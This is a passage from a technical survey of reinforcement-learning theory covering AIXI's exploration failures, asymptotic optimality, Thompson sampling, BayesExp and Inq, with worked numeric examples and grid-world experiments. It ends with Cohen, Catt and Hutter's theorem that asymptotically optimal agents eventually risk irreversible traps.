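The proof doesn't show when the agent stops exploring, but we can calculate this for an example in Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Button A again gives a reward of 0.5. Button B either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to B always giving 0, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to B starting to give 1 at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 (the first step), 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

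Never pressing B is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent presses it once at step 0, and keeps pressing it only if it pays. With probability 1/4 it gets 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one reward of 0.5 and has a value of 0.45. The trial is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore at some point. Cohen and colleagues do not work out the best policy, and step 0 is not quite the best time for a single trial. If the agent waits until step 2, the chance that B pays has risen to 3/8, and the plan is worth about 0.627.

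Now suppose the agent presses B at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every environment in which B starts to pay by step 100. The probability that B never pays rises to 102/103, which leaves 1/103 for all later starting points together. Even if the agent could collect 1 forever in all of those, another trial would be worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The bound covers every plan that includes another trial, however long the agent waits first, because pressing A reveals nothing about B. The agent therefore never presses B again. If B starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent goes on collecting 0.5 where it could have 1, which is the same loss as in Orseau's theorem.

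The agent stops exploring much earlier than step 100. A trial that succeeds with probability p is worth p + 0.45 × (1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above 1/11. After a failure at step 9, the chance that a trial of B will ever succeed is 1/12, which is below that threshold, so the agent stops after any failed trial from step 9 on.

The example depends on the possibility that B never pays. If the agent were certain that B had a 1% chance of starting to pay at each step, it would never stop checking B, because ten steps after any failed trial, the chance that B had started to pay would again be above 1/11. In the example, each failure makes it more likely that B never pays, and waiting does not reverse this. A universal prior also gives positive weight to environments in which an untried or disappointing action never improves.

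### Why a better prior doesn't help

Orseau's theorem shows that for any universal prior, however sensible, there is an environment in which AIXI fails. Leike and Hutter's later results are about bad priors. They choose a policy and build a prior, such as the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow it. A better reference machine may prevent the malfunctions they describe, but AIXI will still fail in some other environment. Some accounts merge the two results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, for example, cites Orseau alongside Leike and Hutter and attributes AIXI's failure to converge on optimal behaviour to the choice of a bad universal prior.

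Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, note that a Bayesian agent can also miss the best policy in a finite class of deterministic environments, even if it gives them all positive weight. Two environments without traps, Plain and Prize, are enough to show this. Pressing B gives a reward of 0 in Plain and 1 in Prize, while pressing A gives 0.5 in both. With γ = 0.9, trying B has a higher expected value than always pressing A only if the probability of Prize is above 1/11. An agent that gives Prize a probability of 5% therefore never presses B, and if Prize is the true environment, it forgoes half of the attainable reward forever.

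In this small class, a different prior solves the problem. An agent that gives Prize a probability of 10% presses B once and learns which environment it is in. No prior solves it for the class of all computable environments, because B could start giving reward at any later step, and the weights of these possibilities must shrink towards zero for their sum to be finite.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that discounts has to start collecting rewards as soon as possible, so it never has time to explore enough. At the beginning, when it knows least, it relies heavily on its prior.

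### The self-optimizing theorem and its misreading

Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimizing, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. This seems to contradict Orseau's theorem, but it does not imply that AIXI does at least as well as Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which has added exploration and is weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem compares policies that continue from the same history. Leike says the theorem has caused great confusion because the 2005 book was not explicit about how the histories arise. In Leike's statement, some policy π acts in the true environment μ and produces a history. Suppose that at each step t, some policy could take over from π and come close to the best attainable value in every environment of the class, with a gap that shrinks to zero as t grows. Then a Bayes-optimal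 agent that took over from π would also come close to the best attainable value in μ.

The proof again divides a weighted sum of shortfalls by the weight of the true environment. Partway through a history, this is the current weight, w, and the argument would fail if w shrank to zero. The inverse, 1/w, is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. A martingale that is never negative converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so w stays away from zero.

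The theorem thus guarantees that a Bayesian agent makes good use of a sufficiently varied history, but not that the agent will produce one. Lattimore and Hutter point out that their exploring agent is not self-optimizing in Hutter's sense, even on average, because it does well only when it chooses its own actions.

Detour and Late Heaven show why the premise fails for AIXI. If AIXI has pressed only A since t₀, it cannot tell which of the two environments it is in. A policy that takes over and presses B immediately loses almost 0.5 in Detour, and one that never presses B loses 0.5 in Late Heaven. With γ = 0.9, a policy that presses A seven more times before pressing B loses about 0.24 in Detour and 0.26 in Late Heaven. The two losses add up to about 0.5 however long the policy waits, so no policy can come close to the best value in both environments, no matter how long the history is.

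*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* nevertheless lists self-optimization among AIXI's properties. The conditional theorem covers AIXI, as it covers every Bayesian agent, but its condition isn't met.

#### The exception for ergodic processes

The condition does hold for some agents with a narrower prior. Hutter proved that self-optimizing policies exist for the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In these processes the agent sees the current state and, roughly speaking, can always reach every other state.

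The policy that takes over at step t can ignore the history, explore everything from scratch and then use what it has found. Reaching a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps in any one process. Suppose it takes 1,000. If the reward at step t has a weight proportional to 1/t², the next 1,000 steps have about half of the remaining weight at step 1,000, but only about 1% at step 100,000. The share of the remaining weight that falls on this new exploration therefore approaches zero as t grows. With γ = 0.9, the argument fails because the next 1,000 steps have practically all the remaining weight at every t.

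The horizon condition matters in practice because geometric discounting, the usual choice, violates it. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent with a bounded horizon can get stuck even if its prior covers only ergodic processes. A feared punishment that outlasts the horizon is enough to keep such an agent from exploring, even if the punishment would eventually end.

A growing horizon would not solve the problem for AIXI. The detours in Orseau's proof grow with the horizon, as the last column of the table shows, and they cannot keep growing in a Markov decision process with finitely many states. An ergodic true environment is not enough either, because the guarantee requires a prior that covers only ergodic processes. AIXI also gives weight to environments with traps and can avoid an action because of them.

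### Is stopping a mistake?

Stopping exploration cannot be a mistake by AIXI's own standard, since AIXI stops only when it expects to lose reward by continuing. Orseau took this view in the journal version of the proof, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), which describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal "in a certain sense" but "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues also consider stopping reasonable, given how dangerous exploration can be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as normal, explaining that AIXI explores only where it expects this to be useful and "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. That certainty can be modest, however. In the example with the button that may start to give reward, the agent gives up permanently after a failure at step 9, when there is still a one-in-twelve chance that B will someday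 give reward.

Leike gives a case in which an agent does better by not exploring. One slot machine always pays 1 − ε. Of n other machines, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. The agent knows all this except which of the n machines pays 1. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the machine that pays 0.99 and earns one unit less over 100 steps than it would by always playing the best machine. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the true one. It tries about 50 machines before it finds the one that pays 1, and so loses about 50 units.

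Asymptotic optimality favours Thompson sampling here, because it eventually finds the machine that gives a reward of 1, while the Bayesian agent keeps getting 0.01 less on every step. The Bayesian agent's total loss takes 5,000 steps to reach 50 units, and with γ = 0.9, rewards that far away have practically no weight. Asymptotic optimality ignores any finite stretch of time, whereas discounted reward depends almost entirely on the early steps, so an agent can do well by one standard while failing the other.

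This defence of stopping assumes that the agent's expectations are worth acting on. In the class of Plain and Prize, an agent that gives Prize a 5% probability never presses B, while one that gives it 15% presses it at once. If Prize is the true environment, the second agent earns twice as much forever. Neither agent has any evidence for its probability, and the first never gets any because it never presses B. According to Leike, the agent retains the prior's bias indefinitely.

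Stopping is also a defect if the agent plans over a shorter period than its designer cares about. Sunehag and Hutter, in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, study agents of this kind, and define rationality for them in a way that permits optimism, because optimism leads to systematic exploration. The mismatch is easy to calculate for Plain and Prize, where a trial of B is worthwhile exactly when

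probability of Prize > (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

The threshold is about 9% for γ = 0.9 and about 1% for γ = 0.99. Suppose Prize has a probability of 5%, and the designer uses γ = 0.99 but the agent uses γ = 0.9. For the designer, trying B is worth 0.520, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. The agent values trying B at 0.478, so it keeps pressing A.

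## Which agents can be asymptotically optimal

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it stops exploring. An agent that never stops can also fail, because exploring sacrifices reward and the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value has to shrink to zero. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved three theorems about this conflict, which for a time seemed to rule out strong asymptotic optimality. However, the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies, and in 2019 an agent that explores at random was proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal.

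### Three impossibility theorems

All three theorems concern the class of deterministic computable environments, and their proofs need only two actions, up and down.

The first theorem is that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount weights are computable. Suppose the action up gives a reward of 0.5, down gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At the start of a run of three downs, the policy's value is at most 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy's value must converge to 0.5 here, so a deterministic one can have only finitely many such runs. Let T be a step after the last of them.

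A second environment is identical until T. From then on, the third down in an unbroken run pays 1, and so does every later down. The policy never presses down three times in a row after T, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and its value never exceeds 0.5. Pressing down forever would earn nothing for two steps and then 1 at every step, for a value of 0.9² = 0.81. For other discount schemes, the run has to cover a quarter of the discounted weight, and the policy falls short of the optimal value by at least 1/4.

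The second theorem is that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any computable policy, a computable environment can calculate the policy's next action and give a reward of 1 only for the other action. The policy then earns nothing, though a reward of 1 is available at every step.

The third theorem uses the discount weights 1/(k(k+1)), under which half of the remaining weight at step t falls on roughly the next t steps. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this scheme. Suppose the action up gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives 0.25. If a policy chooses down from step 1,000 to step 2,000, its value is below 0.44 throughout the first half of that run, which brings the running average of its value at step 2,000 below 0.485. If the policy made runs from some step t to step 2t infinitely often, the average would not converge to 0.5.

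The policy must therefore eventually stop making such runs. In a second environment, any run from t to 2t after the policy's last one unlocks a reward of 1 for down. Pressing down forever is then worth about ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 1 = 0.625, while the policy gets at most 0.5. Under geometric discounting, by contrast, the runs that matter have a fixed length, so a policy can keep making them while they take up a shrinking share of its time.

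### What chance changes

Leike stresses that the first and third theorems hold only for deterministic policies. When a deterministic policy is about to explore, its value already includes the full loss from exploring, but if a policy explores only with a small probability, its value includes only that fraction of the loss.

Suppose an agent presses down with probability 1/t at step t. In the environment where up pays 0.5 and down pays 0, this lowers its value at step 1,000 by only about 0.0005, and the loss keeps shrinking. Yet the agent never stops exploring. The probability that it presses only up from step 1,001 to step 1,000,000 is

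1000/1001 × 1001/1002 × … × 999,999/1,000,000 = 1/1000

and the probability that it never presses down again is zero. A probability of 1/t² would fade too fast, because the expected number of explorations over all time would be only about 1.6.

Exploring with probability 1/t is enough to discover what a single press does, but the second environment in the first proof requires three presses in a row. If the agent decides independently at each step, the chance of three in a row is about 1/t³, so it will almost surely make only finitely many such runs. A probability of 1/ln t also falls to zero, but slowly enough that runs of every fixed length occur infinitely often. It is 14% at step 1,000 and 7% at step 1,000,000.

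Computable policies cannot be weakly optimal even if they use random numbers. Lattimore and Hutter left this case open, though they thought it unlikely that such a policy could be weakly optimal. Suppose a program with a source of random numbers chooses between two actions. An environment can calculate the probability of each action, up to a small rounding error, and give a reward of 1 for the less likely one. The program then expects at most about half of the available reward at every step, so it is not weakly optimal.

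Lattimore and Hutter didn't consider the second theorem fatal for practical agents. The environment that defeats a policy is about as complex as the policy, and they thought the world was generally not adversarial in this way. They saw a possible problem if the environment contained another learning agent, because the two could drive each other to ever greater complexity.

### Exploring in bursts

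Lattimore and Hutter's exploring agent is weakly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. It keeps a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it starts exploring by choosing its actions by coin flip for about ln n steps.

The agent never rules out the true environment, so it eventually settles on one environment, though possibly a false one. If acting on that environment kept losing it much reward on average, some burst would eventually, by chance, follow the truly optimal actions for long enough to expose the error. The bursts take up only about 95 of the first million steps on average. The agent is not strongly optimal because it must finish each burst it starts, so its value drops every time.

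Lattimore later designed BayesExp, which explores more purposefully and also works in stochastic environments. It measures what it could learn by information gain, which is the reduction in the entropy, or uncertainty, of its beliefs about which environment is true. BayesExp uses a threshold ε that falls towards zero over time and repeats the following steps:

1. It calculates the highest information gain it can expect within one effective horizon.
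2. If this exceeds ε, it follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal action, as AIXI would.

In the class of Plain and Prize, with Prize at 5% probability, pressing B would reveal which environment is the true one, so the expected information gain equals all the remaining uncertainty, about 0.29 bits (0.20 nats). BayesExp presses B once its threshold falls below this value, then stops exploring because it has nothing left to learn. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 never presses B.

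In a larger class there may always be something left to learn, but a prior with finite entropy limits how much the agent can expect to learn in total. Each burst of exploration has an expected information gain of more than the threshold ε, so the expected number of bursts is at most about the prior's entropy divided by ε. If the horizon divided by ε grows more slowly than the agent's age, the share of steps spent on bursts goes to zero, and BayesExp is weakly optimal. A suitable ε exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. BayesExp needs this condition because it can be deterministic, so the third impossibility theorem applies to it.

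### Thompson sampling

An agent using Thompson sampling draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts optimally for that environment. It needs no separate rule for when to explore. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent acts on each draw for one effective horizon before drawing again.

In the earlier example, button B may start to give reward at some unknown step, and the Bayes-optimal agent stops trying it after a failed trial at step 9. At every draw, a Thompson sampler still has a chance of up to 1/12 of picking an environment in which B already gives reward, and it then presses B. Pressing A reveals nothing about B, so this chance doesn't shrink between trials of B, and the agent will almost surely try B again. If that trial fails at step 100, the chance falls to 1/103, so the trials become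 rarer but never stop.

Leike explains why this works in general by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Some have an optimal policy that is also good in the true environment, so drawing them does no harm. Others predict rewards that are too high, and the agent learns that they are false when the actual rewards fall short. Environments that predict rewards that are too low are harder to rule out, because the true environment may look just like them while the agent follows their optimal policies. However, the agent also sometimes draws from the first group, and the higher rewards it then receives are evidence against the pessimistic environments. This argument is fairly easy to make precise for deterministic environments, but the proof for stochastic ones uses a different method.

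Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it acts on each sampled environment for a whole horizon before sampling again. In Leike's counterexample, the agent can collect 0.5 at every step or leave to look for a prize, which takes several presses of another button. Suppose there is no prize, but the agent has sampled an environment that contains one. After the first press, it would do best to turn back, but it carries on. With γ = 0.9, its value at that moment is at least 0.045 below the best attainable. This almost surely happens infinitely often, so the shortfall doesn't converge to zero. Leike expected that sampling again at every step might solve the problem under strong assumptions about discounting.

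### Kinds of convergence

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any discount scheme, which means that its expected shortfall at step t converges to zero. Because shortfalls lie between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the probability of a shortfall above any fixed size converging to zero. Strong optimality requires the shortfall itself to converge to zero in almost every run, while weak optimality requires this only of its running average.

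The following patterns show how these conditions differ. All random choices are independent, and the shortfall is 0 unless the pattern sets it to 1.

| When the shortfall is 1 | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step t with probability 1/t² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At step t with probability 1/t | No | Yes | Yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| From step 2^k up to step 2^(k+1), with probability 1/k for each k | No | Yes | No |

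In the last pattern, bad stretches become less likely but longer. They still occur infinitely often, and each one raises the running average to at least about one half. Therefore, neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other.

Later papers have blurred this distinction. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, and the 2019 paper on the strongly optimal agent both call Thompson sampling weakly optimal. The first paper's definition of weak optimality contains the phrase "in mean", but its formula requires the running average to converge with probability 1. The 2016 theorem implies that the expected running average of the shortfall converges to zero, but Leike left open whether the running average itself does so in almost every run.

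### Inq

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, was the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves this for agents with a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting. Leike and Hutter's 2015 table of optimality notions is therefore out of date where it lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible.

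Inq normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it may instead take a step of an expedition. An expedition of length m is a plan for m steps that maximizes expected information gain. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of all lengths, including those it could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

the smaller of 1/(m²(m+1)) and η × expected information gain

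where η is a constant that controls how readily it explores. The first term keeps the sum of all these probabilities at or below 1. The second makes exploration fade as the agent runs out of things to learn. In the class of Plain and Prize, with Prize at 5% and η = 1, the one-step expedition alone gives Inq a 20% chance of pressing B at each step until it has done so.

Unlike BayesExp and Thompson sampling, Inq never commits to an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row, each time with a probability of at most 1/36, so the chance is at most about 1 in 47,000. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because committing to long expeditions would make the agent's value plummet infinitely often.

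The proof has four main steps:

1. The prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. If Inq kept exploring with a probability above some fixed level, it would expect to gain more than that, so its probability of exploring converges to zero.
2. The probability of each expedition is tied to its expected information gain, so the gain from even the most informative expedition of any fixed length must also converge to zero.
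3. If no plan of m steps would teach the agent much, its predictions for every such plan must be nearly correct. The squared error in the predicted probability of any outcome is at most the expected gain divided by the current weight of the true environment. With a gain of 0.0001 and a weight of 1/8, the error is at most about 0.03.
4. With a bounded horizon, some fixed number of steps carries almost all the discounted weight. Accurate predictions for that many steps are enough to choose nearly optimal actions, and Inq takes those actions almost all the time.

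The third step provides accurate predictions about actions the agent doesn't take, which AIXI lacks. The standard prior needs a small change to make its entropy finite, so Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for a small positive ε.

The fourth step fails if the horizon grows without limit, because Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of time steps, but the horizon may grow faster than Inq learns. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they had no proof.

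### Experiments in grid worlds

Nobody can run these agents on the class of all computable environments, but researchers have compared approximations of them in small mazes. In *AIXIjs*, the main maze had 10 by 10 tiles and contained one dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. Moving over an empty tile gave a reward of −1, and bumping into a wall gave −10. The agents knew the layout but not the dispenser's location, and they could see only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls. Most comparisons used 50 runs of 200 steps, with γ = 0.99. The agents planned by simulating 600 futures, each six steps long.

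Thompson sampling did much worse than the approximate Bayes-optimal agent, and none of its 50 runs found the dispenser before step 50. One reason was that the agent went to the tile it had drawn and waited there until the next draw, although four steps without a reward are enough to rule out a tile with over 99% confidence. Another was that it planned only six steps ahead, so it did nothing useful when the tile was farther away. A longer planning horizon would have let it reach more distant tiles but also made it wait longer at the wrong ones.

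Aslanides and colleagues also gave both agents 100 milliseconds of computing time per action and a planning horizon of ten steps. This narrowed the gap, because Thompson sampling plans with only one environment at a time. Thompson sampling also did better than Q-learning with 5% random actions, whose average total reward was still negative after 200 steps.

In another maze, with 20 by 20 tiles, the Bayes-optimal agent explored a large area and then settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one. *AIXIjs* also tested a dogmatic prior, under which the agent believed that the neighbouring tiles were probably traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting was only 1 per step, so the agent stayed in its corner throughout the simulation, though its maze contained no traps.

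Another experiment supports the use of information gain in BayesExp and Inq. *AIXIjs* compared an agent that sought information gain with two that sought surprising observations. When a tile next to the start produced random noise, the surprise-seekers stayed to watch it, while the information-seeker kept exploring. In the ordinary maze, when the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-seeker visited 99% of the reachable tiles within 200 steps, compared with 87% and 73% for the other two.

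In one unexplained result, the surprise-seekers earned more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent when the layout was known, although they weren't trying to earn any. The dispenser was the only source of noise, which helped them, but *AIXIjs* treats the Bayes-optimal agent's expected reward as an upper bound for agents with the same prior. That bound applies to the average over all the dispenser locations the prior allows, whereas every run had the dispenser in the same place. An agent that searches in a different order can do better for one particular location, so the result doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the program.

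Cohen and colleagues tested Inq with the same software and similar settings, but with rewards of 1 instead of 100. In 10-by-10 mazes, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. In 20-by-20 mazes, it again did about as well as BayesExp but better than Thompson sampling, probably because more of the tiles that Thompson sampling drew were too far away for its planner.

These experiments are better evidence about the approximations than about the theorems. With γ = 0.99, the next six steps carry only 6% of the discounted weight, and an effective horizon that covers 90% of it is 230 steps long. Most of the Thompson samplers therefore drew a new environment far more often than the theory prescribes. The classes were also small and well matched to the task. Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring a grid world well only requires visiting new tiles, which is much easier than learning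 an arbitrary computable environment.

### How long learning takes

A run of 200 steps couldn't confirm or refute asymptotic optimality, even for an exact agent, because an asymptotically optimal agent can behave in any way during any finite period. None of the theorems gives a number of steps after which the agent is close to optimal.

No single deadline could hold for all computable environments. Suppose an agent had to be within 0.1 of the best value by step 1,000,000, with high probability, in every one of them. In an environment where button A always gives a reward of 0.5 and button B always gives 0, the agent would have to press mostly A at that step. Another environment looks the same until then, but from that step on B gives 1. The agent cannot know this yet, so it would also press mostly A there and miss the deadline.

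A time limit could still depend on the environment, but the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and the delay can be long. Suppose that B starts to give reward after step N and that the agent tries it with probability 1/t at each step t. The probability that the agent doesn't try B after step N and up to step M is N/M. If N = 1,000, the probability that it has tried B since then doesn't reach 99% until step 100,000.

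Discoveries that require a particular sequence of actions can take far longer. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 44 steps, and the exploration bursts of Lattimore and Hutter's agent reach that length only around step 10^19. Even then, a burst that chooses each action by coin flip has about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of matching a given sequence of 44 actions. BayesExp and Inq explore more sensibly, but their guarantees don't include a time limit either.

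## Asymptotic optimality and traps

Inq and the other asymptotically optimal agents eventually act well in every computable environment, but their guarantees don't limit how much reward they lose before then. Where some mistakes are permanent, they can lose nearly all the available reward. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved that, in a broad range of environments, an asymptotically optimal agent keeps risking permanent harm until it either suffers that harm or can no longer bring it about.

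### Two unmarked doors

The simplest trap is a blind choice between two doors. A-heaven and B-heaven, the mirror-image environments in which the first action leads to heaven or hell, are an example. After m steps, the regret, counted without discounting, is:

| Policy | Regret in A-heaven | Regret in B-heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with A | 0 | m |
| Starts with B | m | 0 |
| Starts with A with probability p | (1 − p)m | pm |

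The two entries in the last row add up to m, so every policy has a regret of at least m/2 in at least one of the environments. An agent that chooses by flipping a coin has an expected regret of 500 after 1,000 steps in either environment. After one step it knows which door was right, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

Theorists usually call a class of environments learnable if there is an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps in every environment in the class. Leike concludes from the example that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable in this sense. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the same example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls the situation "hopeless" for an agent that can learn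 only by trying actions.

Yet all three policies in the table are strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, because no policy could do better once the agent is in hell.

When Lattimore and Hutter introduced asymptotic optimality, they acknowledged that an agent would count as optimal even if it had actively led itself into hell. They said this seemed unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. Plaut and colleagues object that asymptotic optimality is unsuitable where the stakes are high, since a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

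### Hidden treasure

Asymptotic optimality also gives the agent a reason to enter traps. Leike points out that the agent has to explore them all because they might contain "hidden treasure", and summarizes the problem in words suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

The toy environments Prize and Pit show why asymptotic optimality can lead an agent into a trap. The two look identical until the agent first presses B. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press B in Prize with probability 1, so it also presses B in Pit and goes to hell.

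This argument needs a class that contains both environments. If the only possibilities were Pit and Plain, where B gives 0, an agent could press A forever and be optimal in both. An agent that happens to start with A in A-heaven is also an exception. It can never reach hell after that action, so it is asymptotically optimal and never enters a trap. A precise version of the dichotomy has to deal with such cases.

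### The conditions of the theorem

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if γ = 0.9 and every tenth reward is 0 while all the others are 1, the value never exceeds about 0.94, so the assumption holds.

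Without this No Heaven assumption, an agent could have no reason to explore. If button A gave a reward of 1 at every step, pressing A forever would be optimal whatever the other buttons did. The assumption applies only to the true environment, and the proof relies on the class also containing environments that do have a heaven.

The theorem also requires a definition of when something remains possible. An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent goes to hell at some point. A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those in which the agent has just pressed A. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are

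- a context that a program can recognize and that recurs forever,
- a computable deterministic policy,
- a number of steps k, and
- a probability ε greater than zero,

such that following the policy for k steps from the context always has at least probability ε of bringing about the event. If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible".

In an example environment we can call Ledge, button A gives a reward of 0.5 and button B gives 0. Each time the agent presses B three times in a row, it has a 20% chance of going to hell. As long as the agent keeps returning to A, hell is accessible infinitely often, where the context is having just pressed A, the policy is to press B, k = 3 and ε = 0.2.

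### Trying everything

The main step is Cohen and colleagues' Try Everything Lemma. If the true environment has no heaven, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan of m steps infinitely often from every recognizable context that recurs forever.

The proof compares the true environment with imaginary ones in which persistence pays off:

1. For any number n, we build an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has completed the plan n times. From then on, it gives reward 1 forever. This environment is computable, because a program can simulate the true environment and count the completed runs.
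2. Suppose the agent has completed n − 1 runs and is infinitely often just one action short of completing another, but never takes that action. Nothing it has seen then distinguishes the true environment from the imaginary one.
3. In the imaginary environment, the best attainable value at each of these moments is 1, because the missing action leads to heaven. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. Its shortfall therefore doesn't converge to zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.
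4. The agent can thus be one action short of its nth run only finitely often. If the plan has one step, every occurrence of the context leaves the agent one action short of another run. Since the context recurs forever, the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often.
5. For a two-step plan, the agent carries out the first step infinitely often, by the previous point. Each time, it is one action short of a complete run, so it must also complete the plan infinitely often. The same reasoning extends to plans of any length.

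A randomized agent can't avoid this result by keeping a small chance of taking the missing action. In runs where it never takes that action, the chance that it ever will must approach zero, so this chance adds nothing to the agent's value in the limit.

In Ledge, the lemma implies that the agent presses B three times in a row again and again. After 100 such runs without a reward, it still can't rule out an environment in which the 101st leads to heaven.

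### From trying everything to certain harm

The strong theorem follows almost directly. If the true environment has no heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Suppose the event stays accessible. By the lemma, the agent carries out the dangerous policy infinitely often, and we can pick infinitely many runs that don't overlap. If each has at least probability ε of causing the event, the probability of escaping N of them is at most

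(1 − ε)^N

which goes to zero as N grows. In Ledge, the agent has an 11% chance of surviving 10 runs and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50.

The published proof applies this bound to completed runs, which doesn't account for an agent that stops before the fatal step. Suppose in Ledge a warning light comes on after the second press whenever the third would be fatal. An agent could then complete infinitely many runs safely by stopping at every warning. The lemma itself rules this out, because the light coming on is also a recognizable context that recurs forever and pressing B is a one-step plan, so the agent eventually presses B despite the warning. This repair works if there are finitely many possible observations and rewards and a program can tell from the history whether the event has happened.

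Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It says that an event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible only if its context keeps occurring in a share of all steps that doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose the agent comes to a cliff edge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is 20 times in the first million steps. With γ = 0.9, never jumping can lower its value noticeably only near those steps, so the running average of the shortfall converges to zero even if a jump would have led to heaven. A weakly optimal agent can therefore avoid jumping forever, while a strongly optimal one can't.

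Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, the property that Leike and colleagues proved for Thompson sampling. However, Cohen and colleagues state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in the sense of the lemma, even in environments with a heaven. They also note that algorithms designed for low regret were already known to fall into traps. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since the agent only has to do as well as it can from wherever it ends up. They therefore consider it more significant that this requirement also dooms the agent.

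### Destroyed or incapacitated?

Cohen and colleagues get their title by applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed" and calling the agent incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible. Neither destruction nor incapacity appears in the theorem itself.

They deliberately leave destruction undefined, because any simple definition has awkward cases. For instance, defining it as receiving no further reward would include an agent that had arranged for a copy of itself to continue on another machine. The theorem only requires that some set of histories matches the idea. One suggestion is the set of histories for which a particular person, asked at a computer terminal whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, would be more than 90% likely to answer yes.

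"Incapacitated" is harder to justify. Cohen and colleagues admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program that is unable to destroy itself. For a person or an autopilot, they argue, losing all access to destruction would mean a huge loss of ability, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. This is plausible for an agent locked in an empty room, but destruction can become inaccessible in other ways:

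- **A permanent improvement.** Suppose A gives 0.5, B leads to hell and a third button, C, raises the reward to 0.8 forever. An agent that is equally likely to try B or C first has an even chance of ending up with 0.8 at every step. Hell is then out of reach, but the agent is better off than before.
- **Safeguards that keep improving.** Suppose each dangerous attempt carries half the risk of the one before, starting at 1%. The total risk over all time is then just under 2%. No fixed ε is small enough for every attempt, so destruction counts as inaccessible, even though the agent can still do everything it could do at the start.

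The theorem also applies to good events. If an agent always had some fixed chance of discovering a cure for a disease, it would eventually find one, unless something irreversible happened first. In general, the agent keeps experimenting until no irreversible change remains within its reach. Whether the outcome is good or bad depends on which irreversible change it happens to try first. Destruction is more likely if the world offers many more ways to ruin an agent than to secure its position, but that is an assumption separate from the theorem.

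### How long it takes

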